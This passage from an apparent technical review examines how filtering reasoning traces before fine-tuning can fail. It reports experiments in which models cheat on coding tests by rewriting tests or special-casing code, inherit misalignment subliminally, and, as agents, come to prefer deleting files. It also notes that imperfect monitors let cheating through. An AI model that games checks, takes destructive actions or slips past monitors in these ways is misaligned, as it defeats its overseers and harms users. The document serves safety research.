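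The teacher knew the diagnosis before it wrote its reasoning, and deleting the phrase did not change that. The student's confident wording was still not a good guide to whether it was right. Accuracy stayed low in absolute terms, and a simple search for the training case with the most similar wording identified the disease 39% of the time. The team trained each student only once and did not check individual steps for errors. They also trained no student on traces written without the diagnosis, so the experiment does not measure how much it hurts to show the teacher the diagnosis.

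Telling a model not to mention such information does not reliably prevent it from doing so. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), models answering medical questions were given a grading rubric and told not to refer to it, but between 70% and 73% of their reasoning traces mentioned the rubric anyway.

### Spurious steps in correct solutions

A correct solution can also contain a misleading step when the model never saw the answer. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much. In one trace, the model adds the gifts to get 45, states that Betty needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars in total, doesn't use that number, and still correctly answers that she needs $5 more. The final answer and the multiplication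 are both right, so the trace would pass an answer check and a recalculation of its equations.

Fine-tuning on such a trace teaches the model that a good step can follow a pointless or wrong one. On another problem, the model may make a similar misstep and fail to recover. Setlur and colleagues call this causal confusion, a term from imitation learning.

Researchers tested the idea by deliberately making the problem worse. They took correct solutions written by a fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and inserted steps after which that model usually reached a wrong answer, but kept the correct final answers. A model trained on the altered solutions was less accurate than the model that wrote the originals, and it often produced more steps of the same kind.

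Students learned almost as much from a teacher's failed traces as from its correct ones, but many of those failures were near misses by a competent teacher. Setlur and colleagues chose steps known to lead their model astray, so the two findings need not conflict. Their experiment shows that such steps can do harm, but doesn't measure how much they do at their usual frequency.

A less artificial result supports the same conclusion. When the team kept the problems fixed and added more and more of the model's own correct solutions, errors on GSM8K eventually increased. The team attributes this to spurious steps in the solutions, although repeating the same problems so often could also have contributed.

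Their method scores each step much as Math-Shepherd does, by how often continuing from it leads to the right answer. It then trains the model to prefer alternatives to low-scoring steps, which raised accuracy by more than 6% in the experiment with inserted steps. But these scores miss errors that rarely change the answer, so the method would leave much of what Jiang and colleagues found uncorrected.

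### When does the quality of the text matter?

If users receive only the final answer, some errors in the reasoning may be acceptable when the answers improve. The reasoning matters more when a doctor reads it to decide whether to trust a diagnosis. A false reason for excluding a disease can mislead the doctor even if it had no influence on the model's answer. Hedging and low confidence, the usual warning signs, may not reveal such errors. In the medical audit, the trained student hedged about as often as before, and the confidence expressed through its votes matched its accuracy better than before.

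Later models may also train on the traces. Traces good enough for producing answers may be poor material for teaching medical facts or training a process reward model.

Monitors that read reasoning to detect unsafe behaviour need text that reflects how the model reaches its answer and is clear enough to follow. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure both properties in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. For the first, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and see how much the model's probability for its final answer changes. For the second, they remove the answer from the reasoning and ask another model to predict it from what remains, once with the question and once without. If the reasoning is sufficient on its own, the two predictions should agree.

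Qwen2.5-3B was trained by reinforcement learning on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, with rewards only for correct results. Accuracy generally improved, but the reasoning's influence on the answer decreased on 19 tasks and its sufficiency decreased on 17. The model trained in Argos with an answer-only reward similarly lost much of its ability to point at the right objects.

Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces had the opposite effect here. On eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, the team first fine-tuned the model on reasoning from o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. With 64 traces, sufficiency after reinforcement learning was about 0.65, versus less than 0.1 without them, and the reasoning also had more influence on the answer. The model was weak at these tasks, as Mistral-7B was at medicine, which may be why it benefited. But neither measure tests whether the steps are true,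 so a trace full of false medical claims could score well on both.

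## Can unwanted behaviour be learned from traces that passed?

A model can learn unwanted behaviour from traces that passed a filter, even if every answer in them is honest. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini cheated more on coding problems after training on 146 traces in which it had not cheated. A more ordinary cause is a filter that checks only results and lets a few cheating traces through.

### A few cheats among thousands

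*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where cheating is easy to measure. The model gets an arithmetic puzzle in one file and a test in another. It can solve the puzzle or edit either file so that the test passes anyway. A separate check of the arithmetic, hidden from the model, shows which it did.

The teacher, o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 traces. When it couldn't find a solution, it sometimes cheated, for example by making the test always return "true". The team kept the 15,599 traces that passed the test, of which roughly 190 (about 1.2%) were cheats. They fine-tuned several students on this set and then trained them by reinforcement learning, using the same test for the reward.

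Right after fine-tuning, the students almost never cheated, so an evaluation at that point would have found little wrong. But during reinforcement learning, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%. Without the fine-tuning, neither model learned to cheat from the same reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout.

The team also removed the 190 cheating traces before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried. The damage therefore came from those traces, not from fine-tuning in general. But removing them requires an exact check of the true goal, which many tasks lack.

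### Honest answers, more cheating

The August 2025 experiment with GPT-4o-mini went further by removing every cheat from the training set. Each coding problem came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, a model had to special-case its code, for instance by adding a line that returns the wrong expected value for that input.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the request) that told it to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it special-cased 28% of its solutions. They then sampled ten attempts per problem, selected honest ones, and used a language-model judge to remove any remaining cheats. Finally, they read through the results by hand and removed two or three more that the judge had missed.

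They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o-mini on the 146 remaining traces with the prompt removed, and a control copy on the same traces with the prompt left in place. They then tested both on new problems of the same kind. The copy trained without the prompt cheated significantly more than the original model, while the control cheated less.

The filter had checked the code but not the reasoning. In half of the kept traces the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that one was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, and a faulty test expected 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the mistake and considered adding a condition to work around it, but then wrote a correct function. Such traces were a minority. Of ten chosen at random, the researchers considered two suspicious, one borderline and seven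 innocent.

### Why does removing the prompt matter?

A simple calculation shows how the same traces can either raise or lower the rate of cheating. Suppose 45% of traces that dwell on the tests end in cheating, compared with 2% of all other traces, and the prompt raises the share of traces that dwell on the tests from 10% to 60%.

| Stage | Traces that dwell on the tests | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
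| Before training, with the prompt | 60% | 28% |
| Before training, without the prompt | 10% | 6% |
| Honest traces kept from the prompted model | 46% | 0% |
| After training, if the model copies that mix | 46% | 22% |

(Only the 28% comes from the experiment. The other numbers are illustrative.)

Filtering out the cheats lowers the prompted model's share of test-focused traces from 60% to 46%. Without the prompt, the model's share was only 10%, so training it to copy the kept traces makes it more test-focused. Training might also make each style of reasoning less likely to end in cheating. If it halved the cheating rate for both styles, the final rate would be 11%, still above the original 6%.

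The results for other models fit this account. The researchers trained three more OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest traces without the prompt. GPT-4o then cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. In every model, training without the prompt led to more cheating than training with it.

GPT-4o-mini generated the traces itself, but with the prompt it acts like a different model, so training on them is like training on a teacher's traces. The experiment therefore demonstrates a risk when developers generate traces under one prompt and train on them under another. It does not show that filtering a model's ordinary traces makes it cheat, and the control is evidence against that.

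Pipelines that give the generator extra help, such as the coordinates Argos overlays on images, also change the prompt between generation and training. Student models can pick up phrases from a teacher model that was given the answer, but experiments have not shown that hints of this kind make a model cheat.

The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one small set of coding problems and a multiple-choice version of the same task, in which the model chose between honest and special-cased code. The multiple-choice version at least needed no judge to identify cheating. The researchers do not think the effect explains why leading models cheat today.

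They also reported that training on honest traces without the prompt produced almost as much cheating as training on dishonest traces with the prompt left in. This is less striking than it sounds because, when the prompt asks for cheating, a dishonest trace partly teaches the model to follow instructions, which may not make it cheat when it isn't told to.

### Visible reasoning or a hidden signal?

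Readers of the experiment disagreed about whether the traces passed on the behaviour through their visible talk about tests or through a hidden signal that only a closely related model would pick up. The effect also appeared in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which counts against a purely hidden signal. But it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the traces, so both may have contributed.

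One of the experimenters guessed that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. Training on the code without the reasoning would be a more direct test.

The choice of problems may matter too. If a filter discards problems on which the model readily cheats, the remaining traces include more cases in which the model talks about cheating but has no good opportunity to do it. Sampling ten attempts per problem reduces this bias, because most problems then have at least one honest solution.

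The idea of a hidden signal comes from work by Cloud and colleagues (2025) on *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to it. They had a teacher with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers developed the same preference. They also trained students on a misaligned teacher's reasoning traces, which they had filtered for correct answers and acceptable content, and the students still became misaligned.

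In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues' theory gives a reason. If two models start from the same weights, a training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's on any text also tends to move the student's weights in the teacher's direction.

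Self-generated traces always meet the shared-base condition, but a model has no new trait to pass to itself unless something has changed the generator, such as a special prompt or additional training. The perfect-labels experiment used such a prompt.

### How robust is subliminal learning?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a preference can pass from teacher to student without a shared base model, but that sharing one makes a large difference. They trained small models on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the training runs gave the student a stronger preference for that animal than any control run did, and the median gain among those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different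 order, only 19% of runs did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

They also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same overall frequencies. The random numbers retained between 40% and 92% of the effect in the Pythia models and between 5% and 36% in the OLMo models. Part of the signal was therefore a property of the whole dataset, which a filter that inspects one example at a time can't detect.

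Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model frozen. They also found that the effect depended heavily on the prompt. In one test, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% with no system prompt, against a baseline of 9%.

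Tang and colleagues found transfer after training all the weights of a small model, so transfer doesn't require LoRA. But Nief and colleagues' results suggest that such preferences may often not appear when the prompt changes.

The effect extends beyond favourite animals. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat at chess by tampering with the game, had it write 100,000 number sequences, and trained a student on them. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from control teachers. However, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which carry more information than the text alone. Fine-tuning on filtered traces normally uses only the text.

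*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) separated the teacher's influence from the data's. With the same misaligned teacher, changing the data changed how much misalignment the student inherited. The teacher largely determined which subjects and kinds of task the misalignment appeared in. Misalignment transferred even when the student wrote all the training text and the teacher only scored its tokens, so inspecting the text would not have been enough to prevent it.

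### Agents that delete things

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested a filter on an agent's plans. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting a file, then had it write 400 short plans for tasks that did not require deletion. They discarded every plan that contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "clean" or named a destructive tool. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining plans.

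They then gave the student ambiguous tasks where it could delete, archive or flag something, such as a suspicious file. It chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of this increase came from learning to write short plans with immediate action. A control student, whose teacher had trained on the same tasks with reversible actions, chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time.

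In a second test, the agents could investigate before acting, and their actions took effect. The student destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, the control student in 11.2% and the original model in 6.4%.

The three training runs behind the 35.5% average gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A language-model auditor removed only one more plan out of 1,200, and the average did not fall. The effect also transferred to some extent from Llama to Qwen, where the average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, although one of the three runs ended below the starting rate.

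The filter may have created part of the signal. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, but almost none from the control teachers. Which tasks remained therefore depended on where the teacher's plans had included a deletion, and a student might learn from that pattern even if every remaining plan is harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted in larger models whose filters kept most of the data.

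In 2025, Anthropic found a related problem in models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Khalifa and colleagues report that these models later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. According to Askin and colleagues, filtering out the cheating episodes did not remove the later misalignment. In October 2026, Anthropic showed more generally that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

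### When does filtering reduce the behaviour?

Filters have worked better when the unwanted behaviour is visible in the trace and the filter tests for it directly. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that ran the tests with its own version. Without a safeguard, the trained model cheated on about 79% of new problems. When a perfectly accurate monitor excluded every cheating sample from the training updates, the model cheated on 0.9% and solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole.

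Less accurate monitors were less reliable at preventing cheating. Screening with a classifier that read the model's internal activations failed in one of three runs. Screening with Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, which was only about 50% accurate during training, failed in two of three. Outcomes varied so much between runs that the overall relationship between monitor accuracy and cheating was not statistically significant.

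Screening can also fail suddenly as cheating spreads, because the share of cheats among the samples that pass depends on their share before screening. If 10% of samples are cheats, a monitor that catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 10% of honest samples will pass a set that is about 1% cheats. If 90% are cheats, the same monitor will pass a set that is 50% cheats. The researchers saw something similar in one run, where screening removed more than half of the samples and the missed cheats came to dominate the updates.

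Removing the samples flagged by a perfect monitor did not bring cheating to zero. Some samples solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function. They passed because the solution was genuine, and they became more common during training. Penalising flagged samples worked better than removing them. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept cheating at about zero, presumably because it trained the model away from cheating, while removal only withheld the reward.

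*Never Stop Thinking* reports that filtering before fine-tuning reduced an unwanted behaviour. Its voice agent often spoke its private reasoning aloud, with phrases such as "Okay, let me think." The filter rejected traces in which it detected this, along with those that had wrong answers or other faults, and kept 221 of 1,320 in the first round. After fine-tuning on the kept traces, the share of traces with spoken reasoning fell from 61% to 26%, as measured by a broad detector. The filter's own detector had flagged only 34% of the original model's traces, so the filter probably missed some spoken reasoning.

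The same filter did little to stop the agent from talking over the user. It allowed the agent up to 120 words before the user finished, and the agent's median before training was 101, so most of its interruptions passed. After training, the median was 97. Forbidding all speech before the user finished would have rejected 755 of 762 otherwise acceptable traces.

The filter also made the agent worse at questions that require several searches. Before filtering, the agent made a median of five tool calls on these questions and answered 68% correctly. The filter favoured brief traces on every kind of task, and its first version accepted correct answers reached after a single search. Over successive rounds, the agent's tool use fell to one or two calls and its accuracy fell to 40%. Adding more traces with thorough searches raised accuracy to 60%.

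## How can a filter be checked before training?

The simplest check on any filter is a hand audit, in which people read a random sample of the traces that passed and count the unsound ones. An audit before fine-tuning might have revealed both of the voice agent's problems, since the interruptions and the single searches were there in the text.

If 12 traces in a sample of 200 kept traces are unsound, the estimated contamination rate is 6%, with a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 10%. A sample of 800 with the same share of unsound traces would narrow the interval to about 4.6% to 7.9%. If none of the 200 is unsound, the rate could still be about 1.5%, because at that rate one in 20 samples of this size would contain no unsound traces. A clean sample therefore can't rule out a problem like the one in *Countdown-Code*, where cheats made up 1.2% of the kept traces and two models learned to cheat.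 A sample of 200 of those traces would have had a 9% chance of containing no cheats.

The sample has to come from the kept traces, not from all rollouts. At a yield of 3.1%, only about six of 200 random rollouts would be in the training set.

Splitting the sample by difficulty also helps. Suppose 80% of kept traces come from easy problems and 20% from hard ones. Auditors read 100 of each and find 2 unsound easy traces and 30 unsound hard ones. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the training set gives an overall contamination of 7.6%, much lower than the 30% rate on hard problems. A plain random sample of 200 would have included only about 40 hard traces for estimating that rate.

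A verifier can also look accurate overall just by recognising which problems are hard, as Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* They therefore test whether it can tell good next steps from bad ones when both continue the same partial solution. A filter on whole traces can be checked in a similar way, by comparing the verifier's scores for sound and unsound traces on the same problem.

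The auditor should not be the model that did the filtering, because it would probably pass the same errors again. Even a different model can be a poor substitute for people. The model judges in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study wrongly flagged about a third of sound traces on average. At the judges' average rates, a judge would flag 36% of a training set with 6% contamination and 38% of one with 16%, so its count would barely differ between the two. Human auditors need a written definition of "unsound" before they start, because the choice of definition changed the contamination rate more than tenfold in the same study.

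### What did the filter throw away?

An audit of kept traces says nothing about the sound traces that the filter rejected. To estimate those, people have to read some rejected traces too. Suppose a filter keeps 4,000 of 10,000 rollouts, and auditors read 200 from each side:

| | Traces | Sound in the sample of 200 | Estimated sound | Estimated unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 4,000 | 188 | 3,760 | 240 |
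| Rejected | 6,000 | 20 | 600 | 5,400 |

The estimated true-pass rate is 3,760 out of 4,360, or 86%, and the false-pass rate is 240 out of 5,640, or 4.3%. The 95% interval for the number of sound traces lost is roughly 400 to 900. Developers can also look in the rejected sample for mechanical faults, such as a matching rule that can't parse a correct answer.

### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

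A hand audit measures contamination after someone has chosen a threshold. In *conformal selection*, the developer instead chooses an acceptable error rate, and the procedure uses labelled examples to find a threshold that meets it on average. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applied the idea to selecting trustworthy outputs from large pretrained models, and *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) applied it to synthetic training data.

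Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, give a version for accepting or rejecting model-written answers. Adapted to reasoning traces, it has five steps:

1. Choose a target $\alpha$ for the expected contamination, such as 5%.
2. Draw $n$ traces at random from the unfiltered pool and have people label each as sound or unsound. Call the number of unsound ones $n_0$.
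3. Run the verifier on these traces and on the $m$ unlabelled ones.
4. Give each unlabelled trace a p-value, which is small if few known unsound traces scored as high:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of unsound labelled traces with at least this score}}{n_0+1}.$$

5. Rank the unlabelled traces from highest score to lowest. Keep the top $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$\frac{m\,p_{(k)}}{k}\cdot\frac{n_0+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

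Here $p_{(k)}$ is the p-value of the trace in position $k$. The left side estimates the contamination of the top $k$ traces. The fraction $(n_0+1)/(n+1)$ estimates the share of the pool that is unsound, and $p_{(k)}$ estimates how often an unsound trace scores that high. (Huang and colleagues also add a random tie-break, which makes the p-values slightly smaller.)

For example, suppose people label 399 traces, and three unsound ones reach a certain score. The estimated number of unsound traces that reach that score among 10,000 unlabelled ones is then 10,000 × 4/400 = 100. If 2,000 unlabelled traces reach it, the estimated contamination is 5% and they all pass. If only 1,500 reach it, the estimate is 6.7% and the threshold must change.

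Low yields require many labelled traces. The formula counts one unsound labelled trace as reaching the threshold even if none does, so $n+1$ must be at least $1/(\alpha \times \text{yield})$. At a yield of 3.1% and a target of $\alpha = 5\%$, that is about 645 labelled traces.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the average error stayed at or very near the target, but the share of answers kept varied widely. Qwen3-4B-Instruct got 6.6% of answers wrong on MATH-500. With 300 labelled examples and a target of 5%, the procedure kept 93% of the remaining answers, of which 4.9% were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B got 40% wrong on a medical test. With a target of 10%, the procedure kept only 21% of its answers and discarded two-thirds of the correct ones.

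These experiments labelled final answers, not reasoning, so the guarantee covered only final answers. To control the share of unsound traces, people would have to label the reasoning in the calibration set.

### What does the guarantee leave open?

The guarantee holds on average over many repetitions, but a developer builds a training set once. With 1,000 labelled examples and a target error of 10%, Huang and colleagues found that 48% of runs exceeded the target, usually by a little. In nine runs out of ten, the error was at most 11.4%. With only ten labelled examples, that figure was 21.4%.

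The error target also applies only to the average over the whole kept set. On a test covering many academic subjects, the overall error met the target, but the error on machine-learning questions exceeded it. Running the procedure separately for each subject fixed this. The same approach would work for levels of difficulty, though each level would need its own labels.

*Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) names *exchangeability* as the condition for conformal selection to control the error rate. The labelled and new traces are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint probability. Drawing the labelled traces at random from the pool is the natural way to meet this condition. Rollouts of the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the simplest design uses one per problem.

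A new round of training breaks the assumption because the labelled traces come from the old model and the new traces come from the updated one. If the updated model has learned to write more convincing errors, its unsound traces will score higher than the old ones did. In the example with 2,000 kept traces, if unsound traces reached the threshold three times as often as they did in the old labelled sample, contamination would be about 15% instead of 5%. Labelling a fresh sample in each round fixes this.

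Huang and colleagues tested two departures from the assumption, both on images. When they calibrated on ordinary photographs and selected among artificially brightened ones, the error was about 11.7% against a target of 10%. When they repeatedly retrained a classifier and labelled more images, the error was 5.6% against a target of 5%. They note that the error can also exceed the target when sets from separate rounds are combined, even if each round meets it. Both measured overshoots are small, but neither test involved a language model training on its own reasoning.

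Similarly, *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (2025) shows that taking the overlap of two valid selections does not preserve error control. Suppose two verifiers each select 100 traces, five of them unsound. If the selections share 25 traces, including the same five unsound ones, the overlap is 20% unsound.

### Choosing the target after seeing the scores

In standard conformal selection, the guarantee holds only if the developer fixes the target before seeing the data. A developer who relaxes the target from 5% to 10% because too few traces remain loses the guarantee.

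*Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) removes this restriction. Its method produces a series of candidate sets, each with an estimated error, and the user picks one afterwards, for example the most reliable set with at least 10,000 traces. Whichever set the user picks, the ratio of true to estimated error averages at most 1 across runs, though it can be higher in a single run.

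Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2026), in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, attach a number to each response instead. Let $f$ be a verifier's rating of a response, with higher values for responses more likely to be correct. For each of $n$ labelled problems, let $f_i^*$ be the highest rating of any incorrect response, or 0 if there is none. The e-score of a new response is

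$$e=\frac{f+\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i^*}{(n+1)\,f}.$$

A low e-score means the new response is rated much higher than the best-rated incorrect responses usually are. Suppose there are 99 labelled problems, the values of $f_i^*$ add up to 396, and $f$ is the verifier's odds that a response is correct. A new response with a 99% chance of being correct has odds of 99 and an e-score of 0.05. One with an 80% chance has odds of 4 and an e-score of 1, which offers no assurance.

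The user keeps responses with an e-score at or below some tolerance, and may choose the tolerance after seeing the scores. If the tolerance is fixed in advance, the probability of keeping any incorrect response to a new problem is at most that tolerance. If the user chooses it later, the guarantee is about the mean of a quantity that equals 1 divided by the tolerance when the filter keeps an incorrect response and 0 otherwise. That mean is at most 1. Both guarantees require the labelled and new problems to be exchangeable.

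A filter can keep unsound traces on only a small share of the problems it checks and still contaminate much of the training set. If it keeps an unsound trace on 1% of problems but keeps any trace on only 3%, a third of the problems in the training set could have an unsound trace.

Dhillon and colleagues tested e-scores on the human-labelled solutions in *ProcessBench*, using two process reward models as verifiers. The guarantee held with both, but users could keep more correct reasoning at the same precision with the more accurate verifier. The researchers scored every partial solution as well as the complete one, so a user could keep only the correct opening steps of a trace.

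### Why is a target rejection rate different?

Developers can also choose a threshold that rejects a fixed share of candidates. Xiong and colleagues apply this to single steps as a model solves a problem. A small add-on to the model scores each new step, and the model tries again if the score is too low. They set the threshold to reject 17.8% of steps, the rate they had measured when they used estimates of each step's true value to decide which steps to reject. In use with Qwen3-14B, 21.0% of steps were rejected.

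A target rejection rate sets how many traces are kept but doesn't guarantee that they are sound. Suppose a perfect verifier rejects the worst 17.8% of traces. If 10% of the pool is unsound, the filter removes all the unsound traces, but if 50% is unsound, 39% of the kept traces are still unsound. A fixed rejection rate also hides a decline in the model, because the filter keeps the same share of traces however bad they get.

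The choice worked well for Xiong and colleagues' purpose. Qwen3-14B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.5% without rejection to 60.3% with a target rejection rate of 7.5%, 64.6% with 17.8% and 64.7% with 30%. They could choose the rate by its effect on final accuracy, which is quick to measure when the model is only generating answers. Testing each rate for a training filter would require a new fine-tuning run.

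### Does a second check help?

A second check helps only to the extent that it rejects unsound traces the first one passes. If two checks each pass 5% of unsound traces and their errors are independent, only 5% × 5% = 0.25% of unsound traces pass both. If the checks fail on the same traces, 5% still pass both. The table assumes that 10% of candidates are sound, that each check passes 90% of them, and that the two checks reject sound traces independently.

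| Filter | Unsound traces that pass | Sound traces that pass | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 5% | 90% | 33% |
| Two checks, independent errors | 0.25% | 81% | 2.7% |
| Two checks, correlation of 0.1 on unsound traces | 0.73% | 81% | 7.5% |
| Two checks, same errors on unsound traces | 5% | 81% | 36% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 almost triples the number of unsound traces that pass. In the last row, the extra check makes the training set slightly worse because it removes only sound traces. People can find out which row applies by labeling traces that passed one check as sound or unsound, then counting how many of the unsound ones also pass the other check.

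Agreement among samples is easy to measure when there is no answer key. On the hardest MATH problems, Huang and colleagues compared it with a score based on the least confident passages of a response. With a target error of 2.5%, the procedure kept 95% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's correct answers when it used agreement and 27% when it used the confidence score. Part of the difference comes from voting, which had already reduced the error rate from 8.9% to 6.2%.

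Agreement among a model's attempts is less useful after an answer check because it compares only answers, so it can't detect a model that repeatedly reaches a memorised answer through bad reasoning. Requiring agreement also removes hard problems. If a filter requires at least three of four attempts to be correct, a problem the model solves half the time passes 31% of the time, and one it solves a tenth of the time passes 0.4% of the time. Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* kept about a million traces after filtering with an answer check, a critic and agreement among four samples, but it does not report how much each check contributed.

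The model's confidence in its own reasoning is more directly relevant. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) asks a model whether its reasoning is correct and uses the probability it gives to "true" as the score. The model is then trained to prefer its higher-scoring traces. Because this preference training compares pairs of traces, the results may not carry over to fine-tuning on filtered traces. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ARC-Challenge, with o4-mini judging the reasoning.

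| Training signal | Correct answers | Correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.5% | 79.2% |
| Answer key | 87.4% | 73.6% |
| Answer key and confidence | 88.3% | 81.9% |
| Confidence without an answer key | 87.5% | 81.5% |

(The last model trained on three other question sets as well.)

Training on the answer key alone improved the answers but made the reasoning worse. Adding confidence prevented the decline in reasoning. Part of this benefit may come from length, because the model trained only on the answer key tended to discuss every option, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Jang and colleagues did not have people check the reasoning, and they warn that an overconfident model could reinforce its own errors.

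In their results, when the model trained without an answer key, its average confidence on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.84 to 0.95, but its reasoning accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. A fixed confidence threshold would therefore become looser with each round.

A judge from a different model family is less likely to miss the same errors as the generator, but it can still miss the same errors as the other verifier, for example if both rely on the same faulty answer key.

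### A fair training comparison

Audits and labelled examples show what is in a training set, but not whether removing the unsound traces improves the model. In their theory, Sheen and Zhou find that a verifier changes the accuracy of the accepted answers, their number and the mix of questions they cover, all at once. An experiment has to separate these effects:

| Training set | Size | What comparing it with the filtered set measures |
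|---|---|---|
| Filtered | N | |
| Random traces from the whole pool | N | the effect of selection at equal size |
| Random traces for the same problems, in the same numbers | N | the effect of choosing better traces for each problem |
| The whole unfiltered pool | all | whether discarding traces is worthwhile |

Each pass over the whole pool also takes more training updates, so it needs two runs, one with the same number of updates as the others and one with a full pass.

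Huang and colleagues' small retraining test shows why these controls matter. They trained a simple classifier on 2,000 examples, then added 6,142 automatically labelled examples selected by their procedure, and accuracy rose from 64.9% to 69.6%. The gain can't be credited to the selection, because they did not try random or unfiltered labels, or try adding the 2,000 correctly labelled examples they had used to set the threshold.

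The comparison should cover at least three thresholds, since the best one may lie between the loosest and the strictest. Each training set also needs several runs with different seeds. If the standard deviation across runs is two points, a comparison with five seeds per set can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about three points.

The tests must be large enough too. Xiong and colleagues give a standard formula for the number of independent trials needed in each group to detect a difference $\delta$ between two success rates near $\mu$, with an 80% chance of finding it:

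$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting a difference of two percentage points between models near 50% accuracy takes about 9,800 questions per model. Giving every model the same questions reduces the number, but the 30 problems of an AIME competition are still far too few.

The experiment should measure both accuracy and the soundness of the reasoning steps. As in Jiang and colleagues' medical audit, it should compare the models on questions they all answer correctly and report both the share and the number of wrong steps. The judge should not have been used in the filtering, and people should check some of its verdicts without knowing which model wrote each trace.

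The design uses three sets of size N at each of three thresholds, plus one full unfiltered set. Training on each set with five seeds takes 50 runs, and the version of the full set with matched updates adds five more. That is a lot for a large model but feasible for a small one.
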